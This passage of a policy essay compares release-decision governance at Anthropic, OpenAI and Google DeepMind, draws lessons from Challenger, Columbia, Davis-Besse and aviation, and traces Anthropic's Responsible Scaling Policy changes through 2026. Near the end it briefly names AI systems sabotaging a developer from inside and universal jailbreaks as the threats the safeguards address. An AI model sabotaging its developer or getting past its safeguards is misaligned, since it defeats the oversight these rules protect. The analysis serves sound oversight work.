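For five looks, *c* is 2.04, which gives limits of 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. The table converts them into p-values.

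| Look | Share of data | No correction | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 5% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Chance of a false alarm | | 14% | at most 5.4% | 5% |

The researchers choose the boundary before the trial starts. If they chose it later, they could pick one that the results had already crossed or would never reach.

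SPRINT, an American trial of 9,361 people with high blood pressure, ended this way in 2015. It compared the usual target for systolic pressure, below 140, with a target below 120. After about three of the planned five years, the results had crossed the boundary at two consecutive interim analyses. The monitoring board recommended telling the participants, and the director of the government institute sponsoring the trial agreed. Heart attacks, strokes and related events had affected 1.65 percent of patients a year in the group with the lower target, compared with 2.19 percent in the other group.

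SPRINT also shows that a boundary is advisory, since the first crossing did not end the trial. A committee has good reasons to hesitate, because the boundary covers only the main outcome. Patients with the lower target had more kidney injuries and more episodes of dangerously low blood pressure, and somebody had to weigh those harms against the benefit. The board also couldn't stop the trial itself, because that decision belonged to the sponsor. Its advice was still powerful, because a sponsor that ignored it would have to explain why to regulators and ethics committees.

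AI developers usually retest a model after adjusting it in the hope that it will pass, so the main risk of repeated testing is a false pass. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If the attempts are independent, it has a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. To keep the overall chance at 5 percent, the developer would have to make the test strict enough that an unsafe model passes only 1 percent of the time on each attempt. Otherwise, the developer should count a retest only if engineers have recorded what they changed and the testers use new questions.

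### Error budgets

Medical monitors watch for harm to patients, whereas software engineers at Google built a trigger aimed directly at the pressure to release. The people who build features for an online service want to release often, but new releases cause many of the service's failures, so the people who keep it running want the builders to slow down. An error budget settles this disagreement by setting a numerical limit on failure. The two groups agree on a reliability target, and the budget is the difference between that target and 100 percent. With a target of 99.9 percent, the service may fail for 0.1 percent of the time, or 43.2 minutes in 30 days.

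The team can release as it likes until the budget runs out, after which releases stop until the service is back within its target. A team that rushes out a bad release therefore can't make the next one, which is the penalty people under release pressure care about.

Google's example policy in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) measures failures over the preceding four weeks. If the service counts downtime, the budget is 40.3 minutes, so one 50-minute outage could freeze releases for four weeks, until it dropped out of the window. Even without a freeze, if one incident uses more than 20 percent of the budget, about eight minutes, the team must analyze the cause in writing and give top priority to at least one repair.

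The policy lists its exceptions in advance. Fixes for the most urgent problems and security flaws can go out during a freeze, and the team may keep developing new features if the failure came from somewhere else, such as a company-wide network fault. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what it requires, so the launching team cannot excuse itself. The officer also wants products to ship, but at least has to overrule the freeze personally, and for a reason that others in the company can see.

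An AI developer could treat testing time in the same way. If it plans eight weeks of outside testing for each of five models in a year, it has promised 40 weeks, and it might allow itself to miss 5 percent, or two weeks. Once it had cut more than that, it would delay its next launch until the testers had made up the difference.

An error budget works only for failures that are frequent, countable and individually tolerable, such as late reports, skipped tests and gaps in monitoring. An online service can be down for 40 minutes a month without much harm, but nobody would accept a monthly allowance of help with biological weapons. Severe dangers need a limit that applies however good the past record is.

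### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

These three developers differ in who can block a release, but none has an equivalent of the data monitoring committee with a settled role in every release. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers keep discretion at the key decision points and that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions.

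At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft each Risk Report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Under the version in force since July, the officer's many duties include approving releases, making sure that safety work has enough resources, interpreting the policy, proposing changes to it and receiving reports that someone has broken it. The policy doesn't require the officer to be free of responsibility for release dates, and it doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

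The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other developers' models already pose the same risks. The rule is a good one because competition is the most tempting excuse for weakening a commitment, and it moves the decision to people further from the launch. Its weakness is that the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a "major" role.

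Outside reviewers can publish their criticisms of a Risk Report, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewers. But Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so the comments may arrive after the decision. In future, Anthropic hopes to complete the outside review before the board's review.

OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The group is also asked to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI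 was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't delay a launch by withholding its advice. OpenAI states that leadership may decide without the group's participation and that the group has no ability to "filibuster". This means a launch can proceed without the group's review. When the group doesn't respond, it would be better to pass the question to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can already demand reports. The board can reverse a decision, but only if it learns about the decision in time.

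OpenAI's framework sets a fairly strict default. It bars OpenAI from releasing a model with High capability, the lower of its two thresholds, until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The higher threshold is Critical, which GPT-6 Astra reached for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). If a model reaches it, the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. This is a "stop unless approved" rule, but OpenAI itself sets the standard for resuming development.

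OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds a safety review before a model may advance from research to internal use, and another before outside release. However, it says only that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open who must approve them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, is more useful here. Under it, OpenAI documents why it accepts a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. To turn those conditions into triggers, OpenAI would only need to make each one measurable and name the person who has to respond.

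Under Google's framework, which covers Google DeepMind's models, a model that has reached a capability level for misuse may be released to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. For levels that concern AI research or misalignment, high-risk internal use also needs this approval. Google doesn't name the function, its members or the person it answers to, so an outsider can't tell whether it is independent of the release schedule. Without approval, the default is to hold the release but continue training, because the approval covers deployment, not further development. The function can also let a few trusted testers use a model without a full assessment if it considers the risk of doing so acceptable.

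| Developer | Who makes the final decision | Who can only advise | Default without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus board and trust if the case leans on rivals' risks | Staff experts and outside reviewers | No stated deadline or default |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse | Safety Advisory Group | No release at High without adequate safeguards; development halts at Critical |
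| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Not stated | No outside release of a model at a capability level; training continues |

The companies also differ in how easily a rival's behaviour can excuse relaxing their own safeguards. Google treats the weak safeguards on other companies' models as one ordinary factor in judging its own risk. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection, announces the change, judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic sends the decision to its board and trust. A developer could easily combine OpenAI's conditions, which are the clearest, with Anthropic's better choice of who decides.

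Whoever can rewrite a trigger also has power over the response. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes a recommendation on changes to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership decides. A chief executive who wants to change a threshold therefore needs more people to agree at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed gaps in British law, including the lack of a power to stop unsafe AI. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the committee wants a regulator that could pause risky training and delay or prohibit a release. A regulator would be far more independent than anyone in the table, but it might know less about the model and would need staff who could decide within days.

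### Reporting a missed trigger

All these arrangements depend on someone noticing that a trigger condition has been met and reporting it. If the launch team keeps quiet, the decision-maker never learns that a decision is needed, and employees are often the only other people who know the condition was met.

Anthropic lets staff report a possible breach of its policy, anonymously or by name, to their choice of at least two recipients. These include the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter, even on complaints it could not substantiate. It also shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, because people can't report a missed trigger if they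 never see the figures. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, so a missed step could be found even if nobody complained.

Any OpenAI employee can raise a concern through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and the company promises to track and investigate these reports. Staff can also ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. The governance section of Google's framework mentions "escalation procedures" but doesn't name anyone for employees to contact.

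A formal channel for raising concerns is useful only if people trust it. Former employees told the British committee that commercial pressure, contracts and the risk of losing money can discourage staff from speaking up. Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns addresses one of these obstacles.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni because an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni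 believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

A trigger policy can remove some of the grounds for such a dispute by stating which outsiders staff may contact about a missed trigger, through which channel, and what they may disclose. For example, staff can report that the launch plan leaves four weeks for testing without revealing anything about the model's design. The developer could also have its scheduling software notify the decider and an outside evaluator when the planned testing falls below six weeks, so that no employee has to risk their job to start the review.

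## How triggers get waived, postponed or ignored

A trigger can have a clear limit, a named decider and a sensible default, and still fail because the people it binds are in a hurry. They can waive it, relabel the event so that the trigger doesn't apply, postpone the response, or ignore it. All of these have happened in spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation, which have decades more experience with safety triggers than AI developers have.

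### Six waivers before Challenger

The Space Shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, were meant to keep hot gas from escaping through each joint. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a flight two months earlier. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that the primary ring had never sealed and that gas had eaten away 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the predicted worst case. The gas had also damaged the backup ring.

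Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. He and a Marshall committee responded with a launch constraint, a trigger with a "stop unless approved" default. According to a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint applied until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. But Mulloy could also lift the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row. A commission hearing revealed that someone had written "constraint can be lifted by project manager" on the problem report.

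Mulloy's reason for waiving the constraint was that Marshall now ran the leak test at 200 pounds per square inch instead of 100. At 100, putty in the joint could hide a faulty ring, but 200 would blow through the putty and expose the fault. The explanation was plausible, but the higher pressure also left holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. Nozzle rings were damaged on 56 percent of flights when the test pressure was 100, and on 88 percent after the change. Nozzle rings eroded on both the October and November 1985 flights, and Mulloy waived the constraint again after each one.

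He had also come to interpret the constraint loosely. He told the commission that the constraint required managers to check at each readiness review that the latest damage was "within our experience base". This is much weaker than the 1980 wording, because any damage a shuttle has survived once is then within the experience base.

NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management. The commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. It also found that NASA's safety programme, extensive during the Apollo moon landings, had become ineffective by then.

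In December 1985, Marshall asked for closure of problems open for more than six months. Thiokol proposed closing this one, although its engineers were still looking for a repair. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the proposal, but staff marked the problem as closed on January 23, 1986. Challenger launched five days later without even a waiver on record. It broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard.

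The joint that failed on Challenger was a different kind, between two segments of the right booster, and the problem report for those joints had no such constraint. Enforcing the constraint on the nozzle joint would still have kept Challenger on the ground while engineers worked on both kinds of joint.

An outsider with a list of waivers could have seen the problem by the autumn of 1985, because Mulloy had imposed the constraint and then repeatedly waived it with no lasting repair in between. Expiry dates, the usual remedy, would not have been enough, because each waiver already covered only one flight and Mulloy could renew it himself. Expiry helps only if renewal gets harder, for example if a second waiver for the same problem has to come from someone more senior and less responsible for the schedule.

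Standing waivers, which have no expiry date, can go unreviewed for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 4,222 shuttle items whose failure would destroy the vehicle and its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than 36 percent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that a two-year review then cut the total number of waivers, including less critical ones, from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Many had been duplicates or had covered parts that no longer flew.

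This is good evidence that regular review removes unneeded waivers, which helps managers see the risks they are accepting. It doesn't show that having fewer waivers made the shuttle safer. NASA had also purged its waivers after Challenger, and most of those in force in 2003 had been in force ever since. Expiry dates would have forced NASA to carry out reviews that it otherwise did only after losing a crew.

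The Columbia investigators also wanted an independent technical authority to control waivers. Warwick quotes one of them, Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." They pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that checks the Air Force's rockets before launch and has no cost or schedule to protect. The failure rate was 2.9 percent for the rockets it checked and 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. Independent checking probably explains only part of this gap, because the two groups may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and payloads.

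### Normalisation of deviance, and the problem of hindsight

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. One example is the erosion of the space shuttle's O-rings. The designers expected none. When it appeared, engineers calculated that it could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so they accepted erosion within that limit, with a margin of about 5 percent. Later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, which made the margin look generous. Every safe return seemed to confirm the judgement. By the time a ring lost 0.171 inches, managers were used to explaining erosion and found a special cause for this case too.

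Each decision is a small step from the last one, and no one compares it with the original requirement. The effect is similar to re-baselining a weapons programme, except that nobody has to approve the new baseline.

Vaughan set out to study misconduct and closely analysed three controversial decisions, but found that what she had taken for violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules", according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She thought the commission had mistaken a formal waiver process for an arbitrary decision to ignore requirements. Divisions between layers of the organisation also kept information from the people who needed it, which she calls structural secrecy. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her warning that accidents tend to recur while economic strain and schedule pressure persist.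 If she is right, threatening to punish rule-breakers won't help much, because the people involved believe they are following the rules.

Her finding supports a broader objection to learning from accidents. Investigators work backwards from a disaster, so every waiver along the way looks like a warning. They don't usually examine the waivers that came before successful flights. NASA lost two shuttles in the 113 missions up to and including Columbia's last, and thousands of waivers were in force for much of that time. A waiver by itself is therefore weak evidence that anyone was careless.

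It is fairer to judge the waivers only by what people knew when they decided. The first waiver meets that standard fairly easily, since Marshall had a new explanation and a new leak test. The last two do not meet it, because nozzle rings had eroded again despite the new leak test.

The decision to launch Challenger in the cold also does badly on this test. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that low temperatures would stiffen the O-rings. Managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, though NASA had the data for the undamaged flights too. O-rings had been damaged on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300, although choosing the dividing line after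 seeing the data exaggerates this result somewhat.

### The foam that was not an anomaly

On October 7, 2002, a 12-inch piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis during flight STS-112 and hit part of a booster. NASA had a trigger for such events. If managers classified one as an In-Flight Anomaly, a named part of the organisation had to resolve it or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers had used that classification for every earlier foam loss they knew of from that part of the tank.

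The team that studied launch photographs recommended the same label again. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, senior shuttle managers instead gave the tank project an "action", meaning a task with a due date. The project had to find the cause and propose a remedy by December 5, although the next launch was due on November 10. Managers later postponed the deadline until after the following flight as well, which was Columbia's.

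After the relabelling, no trigger condition had officially been met, so nobody needed a waiver. The relabelling also kept the foam out of Columbia's readiness review, because the rules required participants to discuss open anomalies but not open actions. Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. Foam from the same part of the tank hit its left wing 82 seconds later, and on February 1 the damaged shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

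NASA was under heavy schedule pressure at the time. It had promised to launch a key section of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Delaying the flight after Atlantis would have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond the agreed 180 days. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but many workers described it, and the investigators believed the workers. The investigators concluded only that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. That limited conclusion is reasonable because nobody recorded choosing the weaker label to save time.

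The stronger label might not have saved Columbia, because managers had been treating it less strictly for years before they dropped it. In 1983 they closed a foam anomaly after repairing the damaged tiles, without dealing with the foam. From 1992 they sometimes launched while an anomaly was still open, and they launched ten more missions before closing one from a 1997 flight.

They did write down their reasons for flying. A slide at the next readiness review included the false claim that the relevant part of the tank had not changed in dozens of flights. NASA's safety office put the chance of avoiding another such foam loss at 99 percent, but NASA already knew of four losses in about 71 flights with usable photographs, or nearly 6 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one more loss during the two flights before the tank project had to report was about 11 percent, compared with 2 percent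 using the safety office's figure. The investigators later found two losses that NASA had missed. Including those and Columbia's own, the rate was about 10 percent per flight.

During Columbia's mission, Linda Ham, who led the mission's management team, reread the argument for flying. She wrote "Rationale was lousy then and still is" to a colleague who, like her, had attended the review that accepted the argument.

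Written reasons are therefore weak protection if everyone who reads them wants to launch. They are more useful if the reader isn't responsible for meeting the schedule and can reject them. They also let an outsider check the facts later, as the investigators did with the claim that the tank hadn't changed.

The best way to counter relabelling is to tie the response to something measurable. If NASA's rule had covered any piece of foam above a set size, managers could have avoided it only by openly changing the rule or granting a waiver. Staff should also count events by what happened, whatever label managers gave them. NASA entered foam strikes in its main problem database only if managers called them anomalies, so each downgrade also made the trend look better. An outsider with a list of foam losses could have noticed that similar events had received different labels, and that the answer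 was due only after the flights that depended on it.

### Davis-Besse's seven-week delay

In August 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned operators about cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could blow the nozzle out. The NRC wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to inspect its nozzles by the end of the year. NRC staff got as far as drafting an announcement of an order to shut the plant down by December 31. The draft is listed among NRC documents.

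The operator, FirstEnergy, resisted, and the staff agreed to let the plant run until February 16, 2002, when it shut down for refuelling and the inspection. Five of the 69 nozzles had cracks. Workers also found a cavity in the lid about 4 by 5 inches across and 6 inches deep (NRC, 2002). Acid from the cooling water had eaten through the steel and left only a thin stainless-steel liner to hold back the pressure. GAO (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

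The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, strongly objected. In his reply, NRC (2003), he argued that the inspection had confirmed the staff's judgement that the extra risk of losing a nozzle was "acceptably small", and that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. A member of the Inspector General's office told ENR that the report was accurate but that people were reading too much into it: "We didn't say that the staff sacrificed public health and safety."

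Meserve was probably right about the nozzles. But he gave no weight to the fact that an inspection can also find problems nobody is looking for. The staff had weighed the expense of an early shutdown against the risk from cracks, while the greater danger was a hole they didn't know about.

The hole came from acid that had been eating into the lid for years, not from the delay. During an outage in 2000, an NRC inspector was shown a photograph of rust and acid deposits on the lid, and missing that sign was a worse failure than the postponement. Still, the postponement let the plant run for another 47 days with a badly weakened lid.

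Postponement is tempting because each delay seems to add little risk. If the risk is constant, a 47-day delay adds only about 13 percent of a year's risk. The next 47 days add the same amount, so a manager who accepts this argument once has little reason to reject it at the new deadline. A rule should therefore allow one extension of a fixed length and require approval from a higher authority for a second. The Davis-Besse extension ended on its new date, unlike the work on the shuttle's foam.

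The decision also needs a standard. GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown. Staff borrowed guidance meant for changes to a plant's licence, didn't always follow it, and mostly didn't document how they applied it. A regulator may have good reasons to consider the cost of a shutdown, but it should state them openly. The record would then show how much weight the staff gave to FirstEnergy's finances. The Inspector General and the chairman were still arguing about that a year later.

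An outsider can look for a new deadline that happens to suit the business, or an order that staff drafted but never issued. These are reasons to ask questions, not proof that anyone acted badly, since combining an inspection with a planned shutdown can be sensible. Evidence that limits on extensions prevent accidents is harder to find. Davis-Besse shows why they might, but it offers no comparison with a regulator that had such limits.

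### Pilots who keep descending

Airline pilots face a trigger on every landing. By a set height, commonly 1,000 feet, or 500 feet in clear weather, the aircraft should be on the correct path at the correct speed, with its wheels and flaps in position. If it isn't, the approach is unstable and the pilots must go around, which means climbing away and trying again.

Flight crews almost never go around after an unstable approach, even though the rule says they should. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that about 4 percent of approaches were unstable, and that crews continued to land in about 97 percent of those. In a million approaches, 40,000 should therefore end in a go-around, but only 1,200 would. Crews usually ignore the rule without anyone granting a waiver or relabeling the approach.

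Nearly all of these landings end safely, so pilots come to believe the rule is too cautious. But the rare failures are serious. The Foundation estimated that going around could have prevented 83 percent of the accidents in which aircraft ran off a runway over 16 years, and more than half of all accidents it considered.

It also surveyed more than 2,000 pilots to find out why they carried on. Many thought the limits were unrealistic for the conditions they flew in. Those who had continued an unstable approach tended to have been less aware of the risks than those who had gone around, and to have discussed them less with the other pilot. Airline managers often did little about violations, so pilots had no reason to think anyone minded.

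Some of the pilots' reluctance is reasonable. A go-around close to the ground is demanding, and crews rarely practise it in normal flying. The Foundation found that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits or running low on fuel. Always following the old rule would therefore have created some new dangers.

The Foundation proposed separating the target from the final limit. Pilots would still aim to be stable early and would call out any deviation as they descended, giving them time to correct it. The limit at which they must go around would drop to about 300 feet. The Foundation also wanted airlines to track compliance and managers to act on what they found.

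A lower limit can stop more bad landings if crews respect it. Of 1,000 approaches that are unstable at the higher point, crews now abandon about 30. If 200 were still unstable at 300 feet, and pilots abandoned half of those because they found the limit realistic, they would abandon 100 approaches, more than three times as many as now, and in the most dangerous cases. The figures for the 300-foot limit are invented, and the proposal would fail if pilots ignored the new limit as readily as the old one. The Foundation's case rests mainly on surveys, flight data and expert judgement, so the remedy is promising but still needs testing against accident rates.

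Moving a limit because people keep breaking it can differ from normalisation of deviance in how the change is made, although the two look alike. Mulloy accepted more erosion one flight at a time, with a launch approaching, and treated safe returns as proof. The Foundation studied thousands of approaches with no particular landing pending, considered the danger on both sides, and proposed a stricter response at the new limit. An organisation that wants to loosen a rule should be able to say what harm the old limit caused and what evidence would make it tighten the rule again.

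The 97 percent figure is available only because flight recorders log every approach, whether or not the pilots report a problem. Without such a count, outsiders would see only a sensible rule and many safe landings.

### Putting the counter-measures into a developer's rules

An AI developer could experience all four failures with a single trigger, such as the one from earlier sections that requires a review if a launch plan leaves less than six weeks for outside testing.

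| Failure | What it might look like | What an outsider could check | A rule that makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waived | An executive allows four weeks "just this once", three launches running | Waivers in a row, and who signed them | Each waiver covers one launch, and a second within a year needs the board |
| Reclassified | A new model becomes a "minor update" that needs no outside testing | Test scores of "minor" and "major" releases | Measured gains over the last fully tested model decide the category |
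| Postponed | The last two weeks of testing move to after the launch | Original and actual dates of each test | One extension of fixed length, with the release frozen until it ends |
| Ignored | The plan leaves five weeks and nobody opens a review | Launch plans compared with the list of reviews | Scheduling software opens the review automatically |

Every quarter, the developer should also publish how many launches it made, how often the condition was met, and how many of those cases led to a review, a waiver or an extension. It needs to include the launches that went smoothly, since the O-ring data made sense only with the undamaged flights. Two reported waivers in a year look fine if the condition was met 20 times and the other 18 cases led to reviews, but not if 15 of those 18 led to nothing.

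These counts can also show that the trigger itself is wrong. If teams ignore it most of the time, the developer should find out whether they are careless or whether six weeks is unrealistic for small releases. It could then keep six weeks as the target and set a lower minimum that nobody may waive alone. It should make that change between launches, with an outside evaluator's agreement, so that a team facing a deadline can't lower its own limit.

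Publishing counts of waivers gives managers a reason to avoid recording them. Automatic logs reduce this problem for dates and test scores, but not for judgements such as whether a test was thorough. A developer that rewrites its whole safety framework can also remove both the trigger and the duty to count waivers, so the publishing rule needs its own notice period before anyone can change it.

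## Anthropic's evaluation intervals and pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It keeps the old texts online with a dated log of changes, so outsiders can see what it promised, when it changed the promise and why.

Timing is the most useful evidence for judging these changes. A company that loosens a requirement long before it affects any model may well be correcting a mistake, but pressure is a more likely explanation if the change comes just as the requirement starts to apply. Anthropic published reasons for nearly every change, but it did not justify any of them by a condition it had set beforehand. It has always had a procedure for amending the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a new text by the day it takes effect and list the differences,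 but does not require a waiting period or any particular event first.

Some of Anthropic's changes both reflected learning and relaxed a commitment. A change reflects learning if new evidence shows that the old requirement did little for safety or that another would do more. It relaxes a commitment if the new version requires less and the evidence shows only that the old one was hard to meet.

| Version | In force from | Main loosening or narrowing | Main addition |
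|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Longer time between evaluations; no fixed safety buffer | Threshold for AI research ability |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | No promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance | Review of all thresholds at each safeguard upgrade |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No general commitment to pause | Risk Reports, public roadmap, commitments tied to rivals |
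| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Narrower reading of the automated-research threshold | |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | | Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Narrower threshold for novel weapons | |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Automated-research threshold revised again; fewer staff see full reports | Duty to disclose that a report has redactions |

### The first year

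The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 required more dangerous models to have stronger security and better protection against misuse. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

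Anthropic intended its evaluation rules to give warning before a pause became necessary. A model that passed with the full sixfold buffer could grow fourfold in compute, the interval between tests, and still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several shortfalls. It had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It had also changed its tests of autonomous ability without first amending the policy, which the text could be read to require. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed at most a minimal risk.

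The three-day overrun was about 3 percent of the three-month interval, and Anthropic believed the extra days had improved the tests. It then doubled the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush. A rushed test can miss abilities that a slower one would find, but being three days late doesn't show that the teams needed three more months. Anthropic could have allowed a two-week grace period, or kept a quick check every three months and done the thorough one every six.

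Anthropic's switch to informal estimates avoided false precision. Removing the buffer was more problematic, because the buffer had made the time between tests safe and the same revision lengthened that time. The fourfold compute rule survived and could still force an early test. Anthropic loosened both requirements after they had taken effect and it had already fallen short of them. The changes reflected some learning, but judged on timing alone, they look like relaxation.

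Two other changes in 2024 are easier to defend. The original policy would have required stronger safeguards automatically once a model reached a set level of autonomous ability. Anthropic replaced this stop with a review, a checkpoint that prompted more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that the level it first chose didn't justify ASL-3. It also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, which puts the burden of proof on the company but lets it choose the evidence.

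### Two changes just before ASL-3

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had loosened two related requirements in the eight weeks before that.

The first was a promise that Anthropic would define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Its upcoming ASL-3 model would therefore have required ASL-4 evaluations, but Anthropic dropped the promise on March 31, 52 days before the release. Developers work on a model for months before releasing it, so the promise may already have been binding. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels, which is reasonable, because a model could be far ahead in AI research and ordinary in biology.

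Anthropic replaced that promise with a commitment to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a reassessment trigger, with a clear condition and a required response, but it is weaker than the original promise because a review can end without anyone writing a new test. The same revision added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two, so Anthropic was still doing some planning for the next level.

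The other change narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which specifies which attackers a developer should be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. On May 14, eight days before first applying the standard, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research publicly objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute.

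Anthropic argued that insiders mattered little to the dangers ASL-3 addressed. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. For automated AI research, it mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing a model.

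The point about sabotage is sound. The one about weapons is weaker, because if a single employee published the weights, everyone would have an unprotected model that Anthropic couldn't patch the way it can patch a jailbreak. The timing is also hard to excuse. Anthropic had revised the policy only six weeks earlier without making this change, and in explaining the change it cited no new evidence from those weeks. If Anthropic could have met the old standard on May 22, the change had little effect on the launch, but otherwise it spared the company a delay. An outside evaluator could have answered most of the criticism by confirming that the old standard was within reach.

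### The argument for dropping the pause

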